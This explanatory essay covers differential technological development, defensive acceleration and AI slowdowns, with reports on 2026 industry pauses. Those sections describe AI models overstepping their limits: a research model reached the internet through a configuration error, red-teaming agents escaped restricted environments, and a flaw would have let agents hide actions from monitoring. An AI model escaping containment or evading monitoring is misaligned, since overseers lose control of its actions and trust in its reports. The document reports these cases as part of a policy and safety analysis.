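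Nobody has to settle that dispute before acting, because some mistakes about the speed of AI progress do less harm than others. If governments agree to a temporary ban on probes beyond the Solar System and AI progress turns out to be slow, they lose almost nothing, since nobody will have a settlement probe ready to launch. But if a health agency cancels its drug searches because it expects AI to take over, and the AI arrives 15 years late, patients will wait years longer for the drugs.

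## Can the remedy be made to come first?

A health agency that doubts AI will arrive in time can keep searching for drugs by hand, but it can also pay engineers to build better search tools sooner. Differential technological development applies the same thinking to dangerous technologies by trying to develop protections first.

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes in full the 2002 passage in which Bostrom named the policy. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that governments could still affect how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first. In biotechnology, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

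The order can matter even if people eventually invent everything. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that nothing required long sea voyages to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Drawing on a 2022 paper he wrote with Jonas Sandbrink and others, he describes three kinds of protective technology:

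| Kind | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without modifying the dangerous technology | Vaccines against an engineered virus |
| Substitute technology | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power, refrigerants that spare the ozone layer |

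Safety technology often works badly when people add it late. The United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, and Sandberg notes that officers may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

Funders can speed up a protective technology by paying for research or by promising to buy the result. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Governments that subsidised panels when they were expensive therefore made them cheap sooner.

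Disagreement among funders also helps protective research. Suppose ten funders judge a useful project independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one will fund it is still 97 per cent (1 − 0.7^10). The same arithmetic makes a harmful project hard to hold back. If each of the ten has only a 20 per cent chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. This is one reason Sandberg puts more effort into speeding up protection than into slowing down danger.

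He finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rule. The American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. A 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers has mostly held, and few armies seem to have wanted them. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous data centre, which would make a ban easier to enforce, but a finished model is easy to copy, and nearly every government and large company wants one.

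Sandberg's clearest example of protection coming first is encryption that can resist a quantum computer. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break most of the encryption in use today, but nobody has built one. The US standards agency began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Even that may be too late for some secrets, because a spy can record messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that secrets are at risk if the years they must stay secret, plus the years needed to replace the encryption, exceed the years until the machine exists. If medical records must stay private for ten years, the replacement takes eight years and the machine is 15 years away, some records can be decrypted three years too soon.

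### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but he doesn't think all of it deserves equal encouragement. He proposes investing heavily in technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc".

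The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because Buterin wants protections that work without putting a powerful authority in charge. He mentions Switzerland, where mountains helped people govern themselves by making the country hard to conquer, and he wants technology to give everyone some of that advantage. This is almost the opposite of the universal surveillance that Bostrom described. Clean indoor air protects people from a new virus even if nobody knows who released it, and secure software protects dissidents as well as banks. Buterin also lists tools that help people judge information, such as the notes that users of the social network X add to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

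Defence of this kind does little against a superintelligence that nobody can control, and Buterin does not rely on it alone. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he first proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that were not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed weekly approval from several international bodies, and the computers would stop working without it.

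### Bringing useful AI forward

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive to AI itself. General progress in AI will make many applications possible, but people have some control over when each becomes useful. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted to speed up applications that improve forecasting and judgement, help rivals reach agreements, or reduce a specific danger, for instance by automating alignment research. They thought even a small acceleration could be crucial if it meant that a protective capability arrived before a dangerous one.

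There are several proposed ways to make the remedy come first. People can collect the data a model needs to learn a task, adapt an existing model to that task, or build software that makes the model easy to use. Companies can reserve computing power for remedies. Institutions can remove obstacles to adoption before the tool is ready.

Suppose, with invented figures, that general-purpose AI will be able to spot disguised orders for dangerous DNA in 24 months, and that suppliers will then take 12 months to test and install it. Protection begins in month 36. If researchers prepare training data that makes the tool ready four months sooner, and suppliers do most of their preparation in advance so that installation takes three months, protection begins in month 23. If the ability to design such orders becomes common in month 30, these two changes put protection in place before then. Nine of the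 13 months gained come from faster installation, which requires no advance in AI.

Specialised tools can also be a waste of money, because the next general-purpose model may do the same job better. Good data, agreed tests and signed contracts are safer investments, since people can use them with whichever model turns out to be best.

### Buying time

Protection may still come too late even if it is brought forward, so people can also try to delay the danger. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, described a modest version of this approach in April 2025. When a developer first gives a model a dangerous ability, few others can afford to do the same. The cost then falls until almost anyone can obtain a model with that ability. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can keep such abilities rare for good,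 so she wants them to use the buffer to work on protection, such as screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks.

The rate at which costs fall gives a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts. In an essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, an ability that first costs $1 billion in computing power would cost about $1 million after ten halvings, which would take just under seven years. At the fastest rate, it would take just over four years. Cheaper chips, theft of the model, or training a new model on its answers would shorten both periods.

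A buffer is most useful against misuse by large numbers of people. It does not protect against the first developer, or against a first model that is dangerous by itself.

Staged access deliberately uses the buffer to give defenders a new model before the public gets it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. But a company can delay only its own model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a simulated attack within weeks.

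Capability restraint goes further by slowing the development of more capable AI as well as its release. Carlsmith says a company can do some of this alone. If it is ahead, it can "burn a lead" by using the time to work on safety until a rival is about to catch up. It can also drop out of the race and work on safety, although the remaining companies may be less careful. Companies can slow down together only if they trust one another or a government makes them.

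Carlsmith thinks making the remedy come first is fairly practical within one country. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise review a company's safety evidence before allowing the next stage of development. He prefers repeated decisions of this kind to one long pause, because each new generation of AI may bring new dangers and safety research has to continue in between.

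### When to slow down

If companies and governments will tolerate only a limited delay, Carlsmith would spend much of it in the "sweet spot", when AI is already very useful for safety research but cannot yet disempower humanity. Suppose a company can delay for six months. If it pauses while 100 people do all the research, it gains 50 researcher-years of work. If it waits until AI can add as much good work as 5,000 more researchers, it gains about 2,550. These figures are invented and assume that people can tell good AI research from bad, but they illustrate why he puts so much weight on timing.

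There are several reasons for earlier restraint. One that Carlsmith gives is that AI that can do excellent alignment research may also help people make pathogens, so the world outside the laboratory could become more dangerous during a late pause. Enforcement also becomes harder over time, because more efficient methods allow smaller data centres to do dangerous training. And a developer who plans to stop at the last safe moment has to recognise it, when it might last only weeks.

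Some preparation makes sense on either view. A government needs laws, inspectors and ways of monitoring computer chips before it can stop anything, whether it intends to stop next year or in five years. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Barnett and Scher, two researchers at MIRI, propose something similar under the name "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), though they expect the world to need a complete halt, possibly for decades.

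People still disagree about how dangerous the next few generations of AI will be. Someone who thinks one of them could escape human control has little reason to postpone restraint.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated AI research might increase capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. Its 1,171 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, nor did it commit the signatories' employers to anything.

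Companies did start slowing down within weeks, partly because they had lost control of some of their own agents. The table shows the main pauses that followed:

| Company | What it stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | AI agents' attempts to break its security, as a test | 11 days |
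| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good results.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company used the time to strengthen its research computers and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

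On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, though endorsing a slower pace leaves open how much a company should slow down and when.

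OpenAI's second pause began about a week later, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

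This is a small working example of restraint at a time when AI is already useful for safety. In days, the agents found weaknesses that OpenAI's engineers had missed, and nobody was training a stronger model in the meantime. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

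### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in a second essay. He said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. He called the six-week delay substantial, because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. He still rejected a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

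Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These moves may matter more than the delay itself, since a delay reduces risk mainly through the safety work people do during it.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that applies differential development internally. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model for safety, alignment and security research but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

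Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that outsiders cannot check any of this, because they never saw the original date for pretraining and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. New versions of the company's products appeared on schedule in September and November. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

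The delay is also small compared with the pace of the work. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at that speed would bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before (2 × 46/52). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate, and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages others to race too.

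Companies that want to slow down together need a way to measure speed. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes one that Pachocki suggested in November, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Companies would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor its behaviour to a set standard. Pachocki did not name the first limit, and no company has made a binding agreement. Better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so a company could keep to the limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

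Even a voluntary agreement could cause legal trouble, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. By early November, lawyers were already advising AI companies on how to reduce that risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). A law like the one Amodei wants would avoid the problem and also bind companies that prefer not to slow down.

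### Telling protection from danger

Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on separating safety research from capabilities research, and Nielsen doubts that people can generally make such distinctions. He finds that well-informed people often disagree about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may feel freer to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments influence their users' minds. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gave it only to his own side before releasing a disease.

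Bostrom's original list is evidence of the difficulty. In 2002 he included surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, and also superintelligence, because it could reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, though he now thinks it plausible that people may need it for protection.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, trained AI systems on people's judgements about which behaviour was better. They were partly trying to make AI safer. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race to build more capable systems.

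Sandberg accepts that people often predict badly. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. But he thinks prediction is much easier when a protective technology acts directly on the danger and has few other uses. For example, a better test for disguised orders for dangerous DNA is a safer choice than a general improvement in AI reasoning.

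Nielsen's doubts are therefore a good reason not to fund whole fields just because someone has labelled them defensive. They are a weaker objection to choosing particular projects and reviewing those choices later, which he also recommends. Funders also need to compare a project with what would have happened without it. Alignment research that makes AI slightly more capable may still be worthwhile if companies would soon have found the same improvement.

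### One undefended domain

Barnett and Scher make a different objection to defensive acceleration, which is that it requires people to develop defences quickly enough in every field where AI makes an attack easier. Excellent computer security, for example, would not make up for having no defence against an engineered pandemic. They think success in every field is unlikely, and call it reckless to depend on, because some technologies, particularly biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

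Supporters can reply that governments can also control the materials an attacker needs, as they do with enriched uranium, so defence does not require a counter to every weapon. Barnett and Scher agree that controlling supply chains would improve the strategy, but point out that it would take much more government involvement. Defensive acceleration would then lose some of its independence from central authority, which is part of what attracts Buterin to it.

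Barnett and Scher also object that the strategy works only if alignment is fairly easy, since companies would keep building more powerful AI in the meantime. This seems right about defensive acceleration by itself, and it explains why Buterin added an emergency limit on computing power. Their own proposal, a global halt, also has risks. They rate the danger of misuse, war and loss of control under a halt as low, but the danger of harmful lock-in as medium, the same as for continued development with little government intervention.

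### Rivals who may not slow down

The most common objection to restraint is that careful developers would lose to careless ones. Carlsmith replies that this depends on what each side wants. In his illustrative example, a government puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. The table below adds invented values for the futures in which humanity survives, including 100 for a future that the government leads. It assumes that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

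| | Rival-led future worth 50, shared future worth 75 | Rival-led future worth 0, shared future worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 67.5 | 45 |
| Only this government rushes | 50 | 50 |
| Only the rival rushes | 20 | 0 |
| Both rush | 35 | 25 |

With the values in the first column, the government does best by copying its rival. If the rival goes slowly, rushing would reduce the expected value from 67.5 to 50. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Two governments that see the situation this way can both go slowly without being forced to, provided each expects the other to do the same. With the values in the second column, the government gains by rushing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it calls for an agreement that each side can enforce.

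The difference comes entirely from how much the government fears a world led by its rival. Reassurance about how the winner would behave could therefore make restraint easier, even if it didn't make AI safer. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush either way.

An American slowdown might also slow China without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on American models' answers and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would wait longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would reduce their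 lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China, but it becomes less certain the longer the slowdown lasts. Chinese companies may get better at original research once they have nothing to copy, and nobody can predict how quickly. Holding back releases also does nothing to reduce the danger that a model escapes during development, because companies can keep making more capable models in private.

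A longer international pause would need enforcement. Computing power is the obvious thing to control, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Research is much harder to monitor. If a leading developer paused while methods kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow those improvements, since researchers need computing power for their experiments. Carlsmith concludes that controls on chips could work for at least a few years, but a pause of several decades might fail.

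Lifting the pause safely would also be difficult. An international body would need to study a country's most advanced system before approving it, and some of the inspectors might pass its secrets to a rival. The inspectors could not judge the system if the leading country withheld those secrets, but if it shared them, it might lose its lead and help any hidden projects that had escaped the pause.

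### The price of delay

During a pause, people would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and wars and engineered pandemics could still happen. Carlsmith weighs these harms much as Bostrom does, but puts an average person's chance of dying at about 0.75 per cent a year, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. He concludes that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks the early years of a well-run pause would easily achieve that, because researchers would make the simplest improvements first.

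The political risks are harder to quantify. If enforcing a pause required one country to have overwhelming military power, or governments to watch researchers everywhere, it could produce the kind of tyranny that many people fear from AI itself. If only democracies held back, authoritarian governments could have time to catch up. Carlsmith considers both risks serious enough that some forms of restraint could do more harm than good, even if the danger from misaligned AI is real.

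He also criticises supporters of restraint who would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus. Research may reduce the risk quickly at first and then hardly at all, while the other dangers continue. A regulator who insisted on proof could therefore prolong a pause well after it stopped making people safer.
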